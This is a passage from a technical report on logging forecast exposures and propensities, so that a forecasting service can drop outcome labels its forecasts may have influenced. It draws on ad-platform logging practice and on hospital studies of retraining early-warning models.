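A forecasting service that publishes only forecasts above 80% could use this method by applying Bing's random multiplier to its cutoff. A forecast of 90% would then have about a 71% chance of publication, and a forecast of 60% about a 21% chance. Even a forecast of 99% would stay unpublished about one time in five, so every question would have overlap, meaning some chance of being published and some chance of not being published. The service can calculate these propensities exactly from the multiplier's distribution.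 Many multipliers produce the same page layout, and Bottou and colleagues got much narrower error ranges by using the probability of the layout instead of the probability of the exact multiplier. The forecasting service would likewise weight by the chance that the forecast cleared the cutoff.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, write that technology firms do not routinely log propensities everywhere. Calculating them for a large catalog takes a lot of computation, and many systems sample an item without working out its probability. A service that only decides whether to show one forecast has just two options, so it can calculate the propensity easily. A service that picks five forecasts for a home page out of thousands has the same problem as the large platforms.

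Their remedy is to log one item that the system could have shown but didn't, along with the ratio of the two items' probabilities. For a chatbot, this means asking the model twice and saving both answers, which doubles the computation. Forecasting services might find this useful for separating the effect of a forecast on clients from the effect of the facts behind it, which they can't do with an ordinary exposure log. Given the same articles, a language model may answer 60% on one run and 70% on the next. If the service picks one at random to show clients and saves both, chance alone decides which number they see. The two answers will often be close together, though, so separating the effects would probably take a lot of questions.

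### Joining a decision to a late outcome

Agarwal and colleagues built Microsoft's Decision Service after several one-off systems had gone wrong. It stores each decision as a tuple (x, a, r, p). On MSN's home page, x is the context, such as the user's location and reading history, a is the article in the top slot, r is the reward (1 for a click and 0 for none), and p is the probability of choosing that article in that context. For a forecasting service, x would be the question and the evidence, a the decision to show or withhold the forecast, and r the outcome label. The logged p is the probability of the action taken. If a question's propensity, the probability that its forecast is shown, is 0.9, then p is 0.9 when the service shows the forecast and 0.1 when it withholds it. A team that uses 0.9 in both cases will give its withheld questions a weight of about 1.1 (1/0.9) instead of 10 (1/0.1).

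The software logs the context x, the action a and its probability p at the moment of decision, under a unique key. The click arrives later, often by a different route, with the same key. A joining service waits a fixed time, 10 minutes at MSN, and then matches the click to the decision. If no click has arrived, it fills in a default reward, such as 0. It releases the tuple for training only after this wait. The system also saves the ID of the model that made each decision and derives each random draw from the key, so engineers can rerun a day's decisions exactly. The team found several faults, including lost data, by looking for the point where the rerun differed from the original.

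Forecasting needs an equally specific join key. A service that matched labels to forecasts by the bank's name would mix up the two IndyMac questions, which could have different labels because their deadlines differ.

MSN made the system its default for logged-in users in early 2016, when it handled thousands of requests per second. The system chose an article at random a third of the time and otherwise followed its current policy. Clicks on one part of the page rose by more than 25% over a two-week test, compared with the editors' ordering, and clicks on a busier part rose by 5.3%. At Complex, a media site with only about 35,000 events a day, the gain was more than 30%. Each decision took 0.2 milliseconds, and the processor load per request at MSN rose by 4.9%. These gains come from personalized choices and are not evidence about forecasts, but the results show that randomizing and logging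 every decision was practical for a busy commercial site.

### What went wrong in the logs

Agarwal and colleagues also measured the effects of errors they had met in practice. They introduced one error at a time into the training portion of a day of MSN data, then compared the performance they estimated from that portion with performance on clean test data. With correct logs, the two agreed within 5%.

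| Error | What the team did to the training data | Gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Some outcomes arrive first | Moved clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
| Override logged with the system's probability | Overrode 10% of the choices | 3.0 times |
| Choice leaks into the inputs | Added an input marking the chosen article | 8.7 times |
| Input overwritten later | Replaced 20% of browsing histories with default values | 1.2 times |
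| Input missing | Removed users' demographic details | 2.4 times |

The team decided how much of the data to corrupt, so the ranking might differ elsewhere. The mechanisms matter more than the exact ratios.

**Overwritten inputs.** Logs often store a reference to a database entry instead of a copy. At MSN, separate processes kept updating users' browsing histories, so by training time the entry could differ from what the system had used. In forecasting, an updated entry can reveal the outcome. For example, a news site may update an article about a struggling company after the company defaults. If the log holds only a link, the model will then receive the later text. A forecasting service therefore needs to keep a copy of what the model read.

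**Overrides.** When editors overrule the system, as they sometimes did at MSN, a typical system logs the editors' story with the probability of the article it replaced. Suppose the system draws an article that had a 1.65% chance of being chosen, and an editor replaces it with a story that every visitor sees. The log pairs the editor's story with the 1.65% probability, so its clicks get a weight of about 61 instead of the correct weight of 1.

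Editors at a forecasting service could bias its estimate of unexposed outcomes even if the log records every override. Of the 400 prominent questions with a propensity of 0.9, the draw withholds 40. Suppose an editor then publishes 10 of those 40 because news about them is increasing, and all 10 would have settled as yes without exposure. The remaining 30 withheld questions include 10 yeses, a rate of 33%, when the true unexposed rate is 50%. To avoid this, editors could name, before the draw, the questions they insist on publishing. Those questions would form a separate group with a propensity of 1. The service could not observe their unexposed outcomes, but the propensities for the rest would stay correct.

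An input that marks the chosen article exists only after the decision, so a model trained to rely on it won't have it in use. Settlement times in exposure records are a worse problem for forecasting. Many forecasting questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, and these can settle early only if the answer is yes. A model given the settlement time as an input could therefore infer many of the answers.

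**Early outcomes.** If the system trains on clicks as they arrive, articles that people click quickly look better than they are. In the MSN test, the gap rose from 1.3 to 1.7 times when the learner gave constant weight to recent data. This bias is extreme for forecast questions with deadlines. Suppose a service asks 100 questions in January with a deadline of June 30, and 30 of the events happen, spread evenly over the six months. By the end of March, 15 questions have settled, all as yes. A model retrained on those 15 would learn a rate of 100%, when the true rate is 30%.

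A forecasting pipeline can adapt MSN's fixed wait by releasing each label at its question's deadline, plus some days for late news, no matter how early the event happened. Defaulting to "no" needs more care than at MSN, where the absence of a click within 10 minutes can be treated as a no. If a labeling model finds no news about a small supplier, the supplier may still have missed payments on its debts.

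Waiting makes the training data older. An MSN policy trained on one day's data got 73% of the clicks of a freshly trained policy on the next day, and 46% on the day after. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026), a paper on keeping error ranges accurate as data arrive, also found that late feedback did harm even in its idealized version, which needed no propensity weights. Patterns in bank failures probably change more slowly than news, so older data should harm a forecasting service less, but nobody seems to have measured this.

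### Checking a log after the fact

A service can test its propensities by averaging the importance weights for any alternative policy. The average should be about 1 if the propensities are right. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, released a log of 103 million advertisements from the advertising company Criteo, with the propensity of each. Criteo used a single policy and a single way of encoding the inputs for the whole period to keep the log consistent.

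In the example with 1,000 questions, the weights of the withheld questions add up to 1,000, so the average over all questions is 1. If the log had recorded the propensity for prominent questions as 0.8, each of the 40 withheld prominent questions would have a weight of 5, and the average would be 0.8. The service can also compare counts. A propensity of 0.8 implies that about 80 of the 400 prominent questions would be withheld, and 40 is too few to be explained by chance.

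An average below 1 doesn't prove an error, however, because choices with tiny propensities get very large weights, and most samples contain too few of them. When the alternative policy chose products at random, Lefortier and colleagues got an average of 0.98 for Criteo ads with one product and 0.93 for ads with two. The problem grew with each extra product, and the team used only the one-product ads for its benchmark.

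An average of 1 also does not prove that the log is right. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) requires the log to hold the probability that the software actually passed to its random draw, and warns that checks on averages can catch severe errors but "cannot certify correct logging". The log of the editor who favored hot stories would pass such a check because the share of prominent forecasts published matched the recorded propensity, but the weighted estimate was almost 10 points too low.

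Randomizing a slice of traffic gives a stronger test of how a platform's choices affect outcomes. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) audited KuaiRand, a public log from a short-video app that sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, the average watch ratio, roughly the share of a video that people watched, was 0.34 for ordinary recommendations and 0.13 for random insertions. Matching users and videos did not remove the difference because, for ordinary recommendations, the system still chose which user got which video, and when.

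The dataset omits the probability of an insertion, the video's position in the list and the video it replaced, so researchers cannot reconstruct the decisions in full. Zhang and colleagues could still use the random slice to measure the gap for each category of video over nine days. Subtracting that gap from the following eight days' figures cut the average error from 0.185 to 0.025. A forecasting service could use a small set of randomly withheld questions in the same way, although it would have hundreds of labels rather than the app's hundreds of thousands.

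### A record for one forecast

The table below shows an example record for a fictional company. The service randomly assigned the forecast to "withhold", but a week later an account manager sent it to a client who had asked about it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Q-2041, version 2: Will Harlow Castings miss a loan payment by June 30, 2026? |
| Forecast | 34%, made March 2, 08:00 UTC |
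| Model version | F-7.3, with saved copies of the 12 articles it read |
| Propensity of showing | 0.2 (routine question) |
| Result of the draw | Withhold |
| Override | Account manager released the forecast, March 9, 14:02 |
| Recipient | R-58c1, a supplier |
| Channel | Email |
| Delivered | March 9, 14:10 |
| Opened | Unknown |
| Event | May 14 |
| Settled (first report) | May 15 |
| Label | Yes |
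| Label source | Trade newspaper article, read by labeling model L-2.1 |
| Released for training | July 14, two weeks after the deadline |
| Exposure before the event | Possible |

The service should exclude this label because the forecast went out two months before the missed payment, to a supplier that could have responded by cutting off credit. If the log recorded only the result of the draw, the service would treat the label as an unexposed outcome and include it in training with a weight of 1.25. Recording only the delivery would lead the service to exclude the label, but would leave no record that a person had overruled the draw.

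If a second client received the forecast, the service would log a second record with the same question ID. Forecasts that stayed withheld also need records, with the delivery fields empty, because the weights depend entirely on them. The question's version matters because changing a deadline or a definition can change the label. Recording the label source lets the service find and correct every affected label if a newspaper retracts its story or the labeling model proves faulty.

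Bakshy and colleagues advise against pooling data from before and after a change in an experiment's design, because users who join later have had less time to react. A service that changes its propensities partway through a quarter has a related problem, and needs to record the propensity it used for each draw.

### Why exclusion should count possible exposures

Advice on exposure logging comes from experimenters, who want to know whether a feature works. Wikimedia tells its engineers to log an exposure only when it actually happens, because including users who never saw the feature dilutes the result. When a service uses the logs to choose training labels, missing an exposure is worse than logging one by mistake. The mistaken entry makes the service discard one clean label, but the missed exposure puts an influenced outcome into the training set as though it were clean.

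Suppose the service emails the forecasts for 360 of its 400 prominent questions and logs an open for 300. Clients read 45 of the other 60 in a preview window that doesn't report back. If the service counts only logged opens as exposures, it will treat the 40 withheld questions and the 60 without a logged open as unexposed. Of these 100, the 45 that clients read settle as yes at the exposed rate of 70%, and the other 55 at the unexposed rate of 50%, so the model learns an unexposed rate of 59%. If the service counts every delivery as an exposure, only the 40 withheld questions count as unexposed, and the model learns the correct 50%.

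Better tracking of openings would not fix this. Suppose clients really did ignore all 60 emails because they covered quiet stories, whose questions settle as yes only 20% of the time. No forecast influenced those labels, but adding them to the 40 withheld questions gives a yes rate of 32%. The service randomized which emails it sent and knows the probability of sending, but clients choose what to open, for reasons that may be related to the outcome. The recorded propensity therefore fits a rule based on delivery but not one based on opening.

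Confirmed views are still worth recording because they help measure how much influence the forecasts have. Here the service has the same problem as an experimenter, since unread forecasts dilute the measured effect. It could copy Wikimedia's empty container by giving every question a page and leaving the page blank where the forecast is withheld. It could then compare labels between the two groups, using only questions whose pages clients visited. This works only if showing a forecast doesn't change who visits, so an email announcing "90% chance of default" would invalidate the comparison.

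If possible exposures count as exposures and every client can browse every forecast on a dashboard, no unexposed questions are left to train on. A forecast must count as withheld only if no client could have opened it through any channel, including search, data feeds and account managers' screens. Exposure through forwarded forecasts is harder to rule out because forwarding does not appear in the service's records.

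### Recording readers without naming them

An exposure log also shows what each client worries about. If it leaked, a record that a supplier requested a bankruptcy forecast on its largest customer and opened it four times in a week could embarrass the supplier and hurt the customer. Platforms mostly deal with this risk by keeping identities out of the log. GitLab's *Experimentation Design & Analysis* says the software company built its experiment framework on pseudonymized data to avoid tracking identifiable users.

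A pseudonym such as R-58c1 has to stay the same across the service's tables. Spotify notes that exposure records are useless to analysts who can't join them to outcomes. A forecasting service depends less on the pseudonym for this join, because the outcome belongs to the question and can be found by the question's ID. The recipient's pseudonym matters mainly for connecting deliveries to the same client over time. It also protects the client less than it seems to, because whoever holds the key can reverse it, and a client who asks about six particular suppliers may be recognizable from the questions alone.

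To decide which labels to exclude, the training team needs the time of the first possible exposure for each question, the propensity, the draw and any override, but not the recipients' identities. The service can store this summary with the label and restrict access more tightly for the detailed log. It can also replace the client's name with a type, such as bank, supplier or journalist, which preserves some information about who could have acted on the forecast. Small types need merging because a type with only one member identifies that member.

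Delivery times can also be coarser, if the service rounds them back rather than forward. Rounding back to the start of the day may exclude a clean label, when the event happened in the morning and the email went out that afternoon, but rounding forward to the end of the day could make an influenced label look clean. Services can also log less context by doing as Wikimedia can, recording facts such as a user's login status only once, at exposure, instead of attaching them to every later action.

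Some organizations may not want an outside service to hold the log. Agarwal and colleagues let customers run the Decision Service in their own cloud accounts, and a technical-support project did so for privacy reasons. A forecasting client could similarly keep its own reading records and report only the time a forecast first became available to its staff. The service would then depend on the client to report honestly and on time.

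Deleting the detailed log protects readers best, but the service can't delete it safely until each question has settled and the waiting period is over. Even then, a service that has kept only summaries may be unable to tell which labels to remove if an account manager admits a year later to forwarding forecasts to a friend at a hedge fund.

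## Hospital studies of retraining on outcomes the model has changed

A hospital early warning system estimates a patient's risk of getting worse from measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. When the risk passes a threshold, it alerts a doctor or nurse, who may be able to prevent the decline. Engineers may later retrain the system on the hospital's records, which by then include patients whose care changed because of an alert. Medical researchers have studied how this affects the model and whether excluding those patients from the training data helps. These studies are the most direct tests of exclusion so far, although most use real patient records but simulate the effect of alerts.

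### False alarms that enter the record as deaths

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a self-fulfilling forecast. A model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors trust the prediction and replace treatment with palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure, and the patient dies. The hospital records the death, so the model's prediction appears correct. If the model instead wrongly predicts survival for a patient who would die despite treatment, the patient still dies and the label is unchanged.

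The data came from 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of which ended in death. Each round of the simulation had four steps:

1. The current model predicts death or survival for every patient in a new batch.
2. Where the model predicts death for a patient who survived, the simulation changes the label to death. It does this with a set probability that represents the doctors' trust in the model. With full trust, it changes every such label.
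3. The model trains on the altered batch.
4. The simulation resets the model's threshold to bring the false positive rate back to a target such as 20%. This rate is the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death, and the simulation calculates it from labels that include the altered ones.

Adam and colleagues then tested the model on separate patients whose labels they had not changed. With full trust, the false positive rate on these patients rose with each update.

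Resetting the threshold doesn't keep the false positive rate from rising. Suppose 1,000 patients would survive with treatment and the model flags 200 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. All 200 are recorded as deaths. The model flagged none of the 800 recorded survivors, so its recorded false positive rate is zero. Engineers aiming for 20% will then lower the threshold until the model flags 160 of those 800. Among the next 1,000 such patients, it flags 360. Over four rounds, the true rate goes from 20% to 36%, 49% and 59%, while the engineers see 20% each time they reset the threshold. In the simulation, the rate rose more slowly when retraining also included the original data, which had correct labels.

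The problem did not show up in the AUC (also called the c-index), a common measure of accuracy. In a simple linear model, the AUC stayed stable while the false positive rate rose, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order.

The AUC did fall for a more flexible model. A version trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did worse than one updated every year on clean labels, but better than one updated on altered labels. Refitting on only the latest year was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it for adapting quickly to a new records system. The false positive rate grew more slowly when doctors followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time.

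### Three rules for dropping cases

Adam and colleagues compared three rules for dropping patients before each update with an oracle that drops exactly the patients whose labels the simulation changed. For example, suppose 100 patients in a batch of 1,000 would die anyway, and the model flags 70 of them along with 180 of the 900 survivors. With full trust, those 180 survivors are also recorded as deaths, which brings the total to 280.

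| Rule | Patients dropped | Recorded deaths left | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop nobody | 0 | 280 | 180 |
| Drop recorded deaths at random | 180 | 100 | About 64 |
| Drop the flagged patients with the lowest scores | Depends on the formula | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |
| Drop everyone the model flagged | 250 | 30 | 0 |
| Oracle | 180 | 100 | 0 |

The random rule needs no record of the model's predictions. Engineers see that 28% of patients died, compared with 10% in the original data, and drop enough recorded deaths to remove the excess. This works only if the true death rate has not changed. The low-score rule assumes that the model's least confident predictions are the most often wrong.

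Dropping everyone the model flagged came closest to the oracle, and the random rule did nearly as well. The low-score rule did worse than the random rule, which Adam and colleagues took as a sign that its assumptions had failed. Its formula may also have contributed, because as printed it multiplies the excess by the number of flagged patients instead of the number in the whole batch. In the example, it would drop 45 patients instead of 180. The rules ranked the same when the initial false positive rate was 5%.

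This evidence for exclusion is weaker than it looks. Adam and colleagues note in an appendix that dropping flagged patients raised the AUC on this dataset even when the simulation changed no labels, so some of the rule's advantage came from something other than removing the model's influence. Anyone testing exclusion should also run the rule on unaffected data and subtract the gain it produces there.

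*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) extended the simulation to data on income and credit risk and to neural networks of different sizes. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, the largest network deteriorated much faster than a simple linear model because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard methods that discourage such close fitting slowed the deterioration considerably. Update frequency made no significant difference if the model kept all its old data, but frequent updates were worse if it discarded old data as new data came in.

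The researchers also tested whether software could find the altered labels without a record of which ones the model had affected. One method retrains the model without a given case and checks whether its accuracy on clean data improves. On the income data, this and two other methods found randomly altered labels better than chance, but were worse at finding labels that the model's own errors had altered. On the credit data, no method found labels altered by the model's errors better than chance. These labels agree with the model's predictions, so they don't stand out as errors. A service without an exposure log is therefore unlikely to be able to clean its labels afterward. Dropping everyone the model flagged was again the best remedy.

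### Warnings that prevent the outcome

Hospitals install warning systems to prevent deaths. When an alarm leads staff to prevent a death, the patient's label changes from death to survival, and the correct forecast looks wrong. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this effect with records of 130,000 patients from the Boston hospital and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They considered their simulation more realistic than earlier work, which assumed that doctors would rigidly follow wrong predictions. Its main setting was the effective intervention rate, the share of correct alarms that lead staff to prevent the outcome.

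They simulated three ways of using models. In the table, specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, with the threshold set to flag 90% of those who have it. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that were correct and still valid when staff used them.

| Scenario | Measure | No influence | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
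| Retraining a model that predicts death | Specificity, average over all rounds | 0.60 | 0.48 (5% rate) | 0.41 (50% rate) |
| Building a new model of death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 (5% rate) | 0.54 (50% rate) |
| Using both models at once: kidney injury | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.44 (10% rate) | 0.33 (75% rate) |
| Using both models at once: death | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.49 (10% rate) | 0.35 (75% rate) |

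After a single retraining at the 5% rate, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%. False alarms among 100 patients who would survive would rise from 56 to 73. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity varied widely between periods, so the averages in the table are a better guide than any single period. On average, a tenfold increase in influence did much less than ten times the damage.

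Performance leveled off after one or two retrainings. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this in some systems. It proves that even when a model strongly influences its data, repeated retraining can settle if outcomes also contain a small signal that does not depend on the model and the training is suitably regularized. But, as in the biased-coin example, a model that has settled may still be wrong about unexposed outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. A retrained score might settle at 30%, which leads to milder treatment than the 50% untreated risk would justify and keeps the patient's actual risk at 30%.

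In the second scenario, nobody had used a model to predict death, but a kidney-injury model had changed some of the death labels. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Preventing injuries removed 18 of those deaths at the 5% rate and 185 at the 50% rate. An exposure log for the death model alone would have shown no exposures. Provenance metadata for a label therefore need to include forecasts on related questions, such as a forecast of a bank's credit rating when the label is whether the bank failed.

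When one model predicts kidney injury and another predicts death, staff who act on one prediction change the patient's condition and may make the other model's prediction obsolete. Of 23,053 predictions, this invalidated 118 for kidney injury and 141 for death at the 10% rate, and 5,841 and 6,962 at the 75% rate. Vaid and colleagues recommend reissuing all of a patient's predictions after any change in care.

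They tried two remedies in the first two scenarios. One gave the model an extra input marking patients whose care a prediction had changed, and the other dropped those patients. For retraining, the remedies mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy, but not specificity. For the new model that predicted death, the remedies made no noticeable difference when influence was strong. The model also came to rely too heavily on the extra input.

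Both remedies require a hospital to know which predictions its staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues call for immediate measures to track "how and when predictions are implemented." They warn that without accurate records, every patient with a positive prediction may become unusable for training. The University of Michigan's summary of the research, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, draws a similar conclusion about any patient whose care a model influenced.

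Dropping only the patients whose alerts led to action has the same weakness as excluding only the forecasts that clients opened, because staff choose which alerts to act on. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a sepsis alert system. Its evaluators reported 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or when more staff are on shift.

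Labels can also reflect warnings that came before the model. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, used records from King's College Hospital in London to compare how well age and hemoglobin each predicted death within 24 hours. Age predicted it fairly well, but hemoglobin, which is low in patients who are bleeding, did no better than chance. They attribute this to doctors noticing and treating low hemoglobin, which prevents the deaths it would have predicted. The comparison can't prove this, but it shows how a model trained on old records might learn to find the patients whom treatment can't help.

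### CHARTwatch, a system in daily use

CHARTwatch, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care, has run since 2020 on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how its forecasts reach staff. CHARTwatch sorts patients into high, medium and low risk every hour. A high-risk result sends an alert to the phones of the patient's medical team and the nurse in charge. Doctors also see every patient's risk group in the software they use to organize their work, and the nurse in charge gets the full list by email twice a day. The palliative care team gets a daily email with the names of patients newly rated high-risk.

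A list of alerts would be a poor exposure log for this ward because a low-risk forecast can affect a patient who never had an alert. The nurse in charge uses the emailed list to assign more experienced nurses to high-risk patients, which may leave less experienced nurses for the others. The system also holds back repeat alerts for 48 hours, and since March 2022 it has sent at most five alerts per patient, although staff can still see the risk group elsewhere.

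The label depends partly on staff decisions. Doctors choose whether to transfer a patient to intensive care, and the original training labels also counted transfers to palliative care as bad outcomes. An alert could prevent one patient's death and prompt another's transfer, so the same system can have both self-defeating and self-fulfilling effects.

CHARTwatch's AUC was 0.79 in a test period when staff did not see its forecasts, and 0.76 over its first 19 months in use. Successful treatment or the pandemic could explain the drop. Staff followed 65% of alerts with the recommended checks of vital signs in the first months and 74% in early 2022, so data from the early months may understate the system's later influence.

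To decide whether to retrain the system, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts after 100 consecutive alerts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*). Clinicians classed 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with. The researchers used these findings to choose settings for simulated retraining, and judged that an effective intervention rate of about 10% was closest to what they had observed. That figure depends on judgments about what would have happened without the alert, which can't be read directly from a chart.

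Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the losses added up. Vaid and colleagues found that one retraining at half that rate lowered it by 8 points. The two studies used different patients and models, and the Vaid results varied a lot between periods, so neither figure refutes the other. The Toronto estimate is more credible for a ward like this one because its researchers checked how staff responded to real alerts.

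Retraining also changes who gets alerts next. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compares two ways of adding laboratory results to a model, updating the old model or retraining it. When alerts were set for the top 20% of visits, the retrained model flagged about 167 of 889 admitted patients who had no laboratory results, and the updated model flagged about 38. If a hospital excludes flagged patients from its next training set, the choice of method will determine which patients are missing.

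### Dropping cases by their label

Colacci and colleagues also tested an exclusion rule. Before retraining, they dropped patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and concluded that this may help. They reasoned that an alert might have saved these patients, so the label "no bad outcome" is unreliable. If alerts can only prevent bad outcomes, then a patient who had a bad outcome despite an alert would also have had it without the alert, and that label is safe to keep.

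The labels this rule keeps give the wrong rate of deterioration, even if each label is correct. Suppose a ward has 100 high-risk patients, all of whom get alerts, and 40 of them would deteriorate without one. The alerts prevent deterioration in 10% of those 40, so 36 patients deteriorate and 64 do not. The rule drops all 64 to remove 4 wrong labels, so the new data show a deterioration rate of 100% among high-risk patients, when the rate without alerts would be 40%.

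The table compares this rule with others. The last column adds clean labels for 100 similar patients from before the system went into use, 40 of whom deteriorated.

| Rule | High-risk patients kept | Rate of deterioration | Rate with old data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 100 | 36% | 38% |
| Drop alerted patients with no bad outcome | 36 | 100% | 56% |
| Drop all alerted patients | 0 | Unknown | 40% |
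| Withhold 20 alerts at random, drop the other 80 patients | 20 | 40% on average | 40% on average |

The true rate without alerts is 40%, so in this example keeping every patient gives a better estimate than the rule that selects on the label. Reweighting can't correct that rule's estimate, because the rule drops all the high-risk patients who stayed well, and they are the ones who would need extra weight.

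Dropping all alerted patients doesn't depend on their labels, so it doesn't distort the rate among similar patients who remain. It causes bias by removing one kind of patient, as described earlier for exposure-based exclusion. In this example it removes every high-risk patient from the new data, so the correct 40% comes entirely from the old data. If a new treatment had since cut the true rate to 30%, the model would still learn 40%. Adam and colleagues kept the original training data when they compared dropping rules, which may partly explain why dropping every alerted patient did so well.

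Their oracle has the same flaw as the Toronto rule. In the batch of 1,000 described above, it drops the 180 survivors whom the model wrongly flagged and keeps the 70 flagged patients who would have died anyway. The death rate among the remaining flagged patients is therefore 100%, while the true rate is 70 in 250, or 28%. An oracle that restored the correct labels would have been a better benchmark.

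A study that measures only AUC can miss this bias. If a model estimates high-risk patients' chance of deterioration at 56% instead of 40%, it still ranks them above everyone else, and its AUC may not change. A forecasting service publishes the probability itself, so the same error would make its forecasts 16 percentage points too high.

Such a service could easily adopt this rule by accident. Suppose it publishes warnings that 100 companies will default, and 64 of them don't. If it drops those 64 because the warnings may have prompted the companies to raise cash, the model would train only on the warnings that came true and learn to issue more warnings.

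### Whether clinicians would accept randomization

Withholding some alerts at random gives the right answer in the table, though an estimate from 20 patients is very imprecise. In 2020, Adam and colleagues objected that "randomization would not be accepted in the clinic." They argued that if a system made random decisions, two similar patients might get different predictions, and clinicians would stop trusting it.

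This objection is strongest against randomizing the prediction itself. A hospital can instead compute every score as usual and randomize only whether staff see it. Liley and colleagues briefly suggested this in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed it into a method and called the patients treated without scores a holdout set. These patients get normal care, and only their outcomes are used to train the next model.

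Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that hospitals should compare the harm to patients in the holdout set with the harm from giving everyone else a bad score. Under their assumptions, which include a useful score and risks that change over time, the total harm from either never updating the score or retraining it on everyone grows at least in proportion to the population. With well-chosen holdout sets and update times, the total harm grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so a 1,000-fold increase in population would increase it about 100-fold.

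Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best holdout set would have about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave about 13,300, but the expected number of cases differed by 8 out of more than 8,000 between the two sizes. Size therefore matters little near the optimum, and they advise erring on the large side. These estimates relied partly on synthetic data because the original records were not public.

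They also explain why a hospital can't avoid the problem by training on patients who had a high score but got no treatment. Staff had a reason for leaving those patients untreated, and the score may have been part of it.

The ethics of withholding scores from a holdout set of patients depend on the illness. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two systems. SPARRA estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set defensible for SPARRA because family doctors weigh many other facts alongside the score, so withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm. They reject one, even with consent, for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates every 15 minutes for patients who may need immediate treatment.

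Asking patients for consent could make the labels unrepresentative, because volunteers may differ from other patients. Randomizing whole hospitals or regions would at least give neighbors the same care. Chislett and colleagues see a dilemma in withholding scores, because the illnesses for which this does the most harm are usually the ones for which an inaccurate score does too.

Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized hospital trials of pop-up alerts for kidney injury in which the alerts changed what doctors did but did not improve patients' outcomes. At the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, mortality was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without. Withholding alerts therefore does not always put patients at a disadvantage, even when a hospital assumes its alerts help. Such trials are still uncommon. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports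 only a handful that randomized groups of patients or phased in a system at random. A single trial also cannot supply all the data for regular retraining, which needs new holdout patients each time.

Hospitals can learn something about a model's influence without withholding forecasts from staff who already use it. During CHARTwatch's test period, staff did not see its forecasts, so the forecasts could not affect the outcome labels. The hospital then introduced the system to two of its seven medical teams before the others. If a hospital chose the first teams at random, the remaining teams could serve as a comparison group. In 2022, Adam and colleagues suggested recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. This would show how much the prediction changed their minds, but not what would have happened to the patient without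 it.

### From patients to public events

A hospital can withhold one patient's score and learn something about thousands of similar patients, but public events often have few close matches. The Boston data contain 31,269 intensive-care stays, and no forecasting service will ever have that many comparable central bank decisions. The random dropping rule is therefore unusable for most public questions, because it relies on a stable rate of yes outcomes before and after deployment.

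Hospital staff nearly always want to prevent the outcome that an alert predicts, but readers of a public forecast may influence the outcome in either direction. If a service publishes a 70% chance that a company will default, some lenders may withdraw credit and make default more likely, while shareholders may put in money and make it less likely. The Toronto argument for trusting bad outcomes assumes that influence goes only one way, so it fails for such forecasts. A service should therefore decide which labels to exclude without looking at their values.

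The size of the effect in hospitals is not a reliable guide to its size in other settings either. The 10% rate at CHARTwatch comes from a setting where trained staff have a duty to respond and treatments may work. Most readers of a forecast about an election or an interest rate can do almost nothing to change the outcome, while a regulator reading a forecast about a bank can do a great deal and may be the only reader whose response affects it.

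Withholding a forecast is usually easier to justify outside medicine. A client who doesn't see a forecast about a supplier may lose money, but can still consult its own analysts, much as a family doctor can judge a patient without a SPARRA score. Forecasts of floods or disease outbreaks are closer to the sepsis case, so a service should publish them to everyone who needs them, even though this leaves it with no unexposed outcomes.

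## Tracking forecasts after the first recipient passes them on

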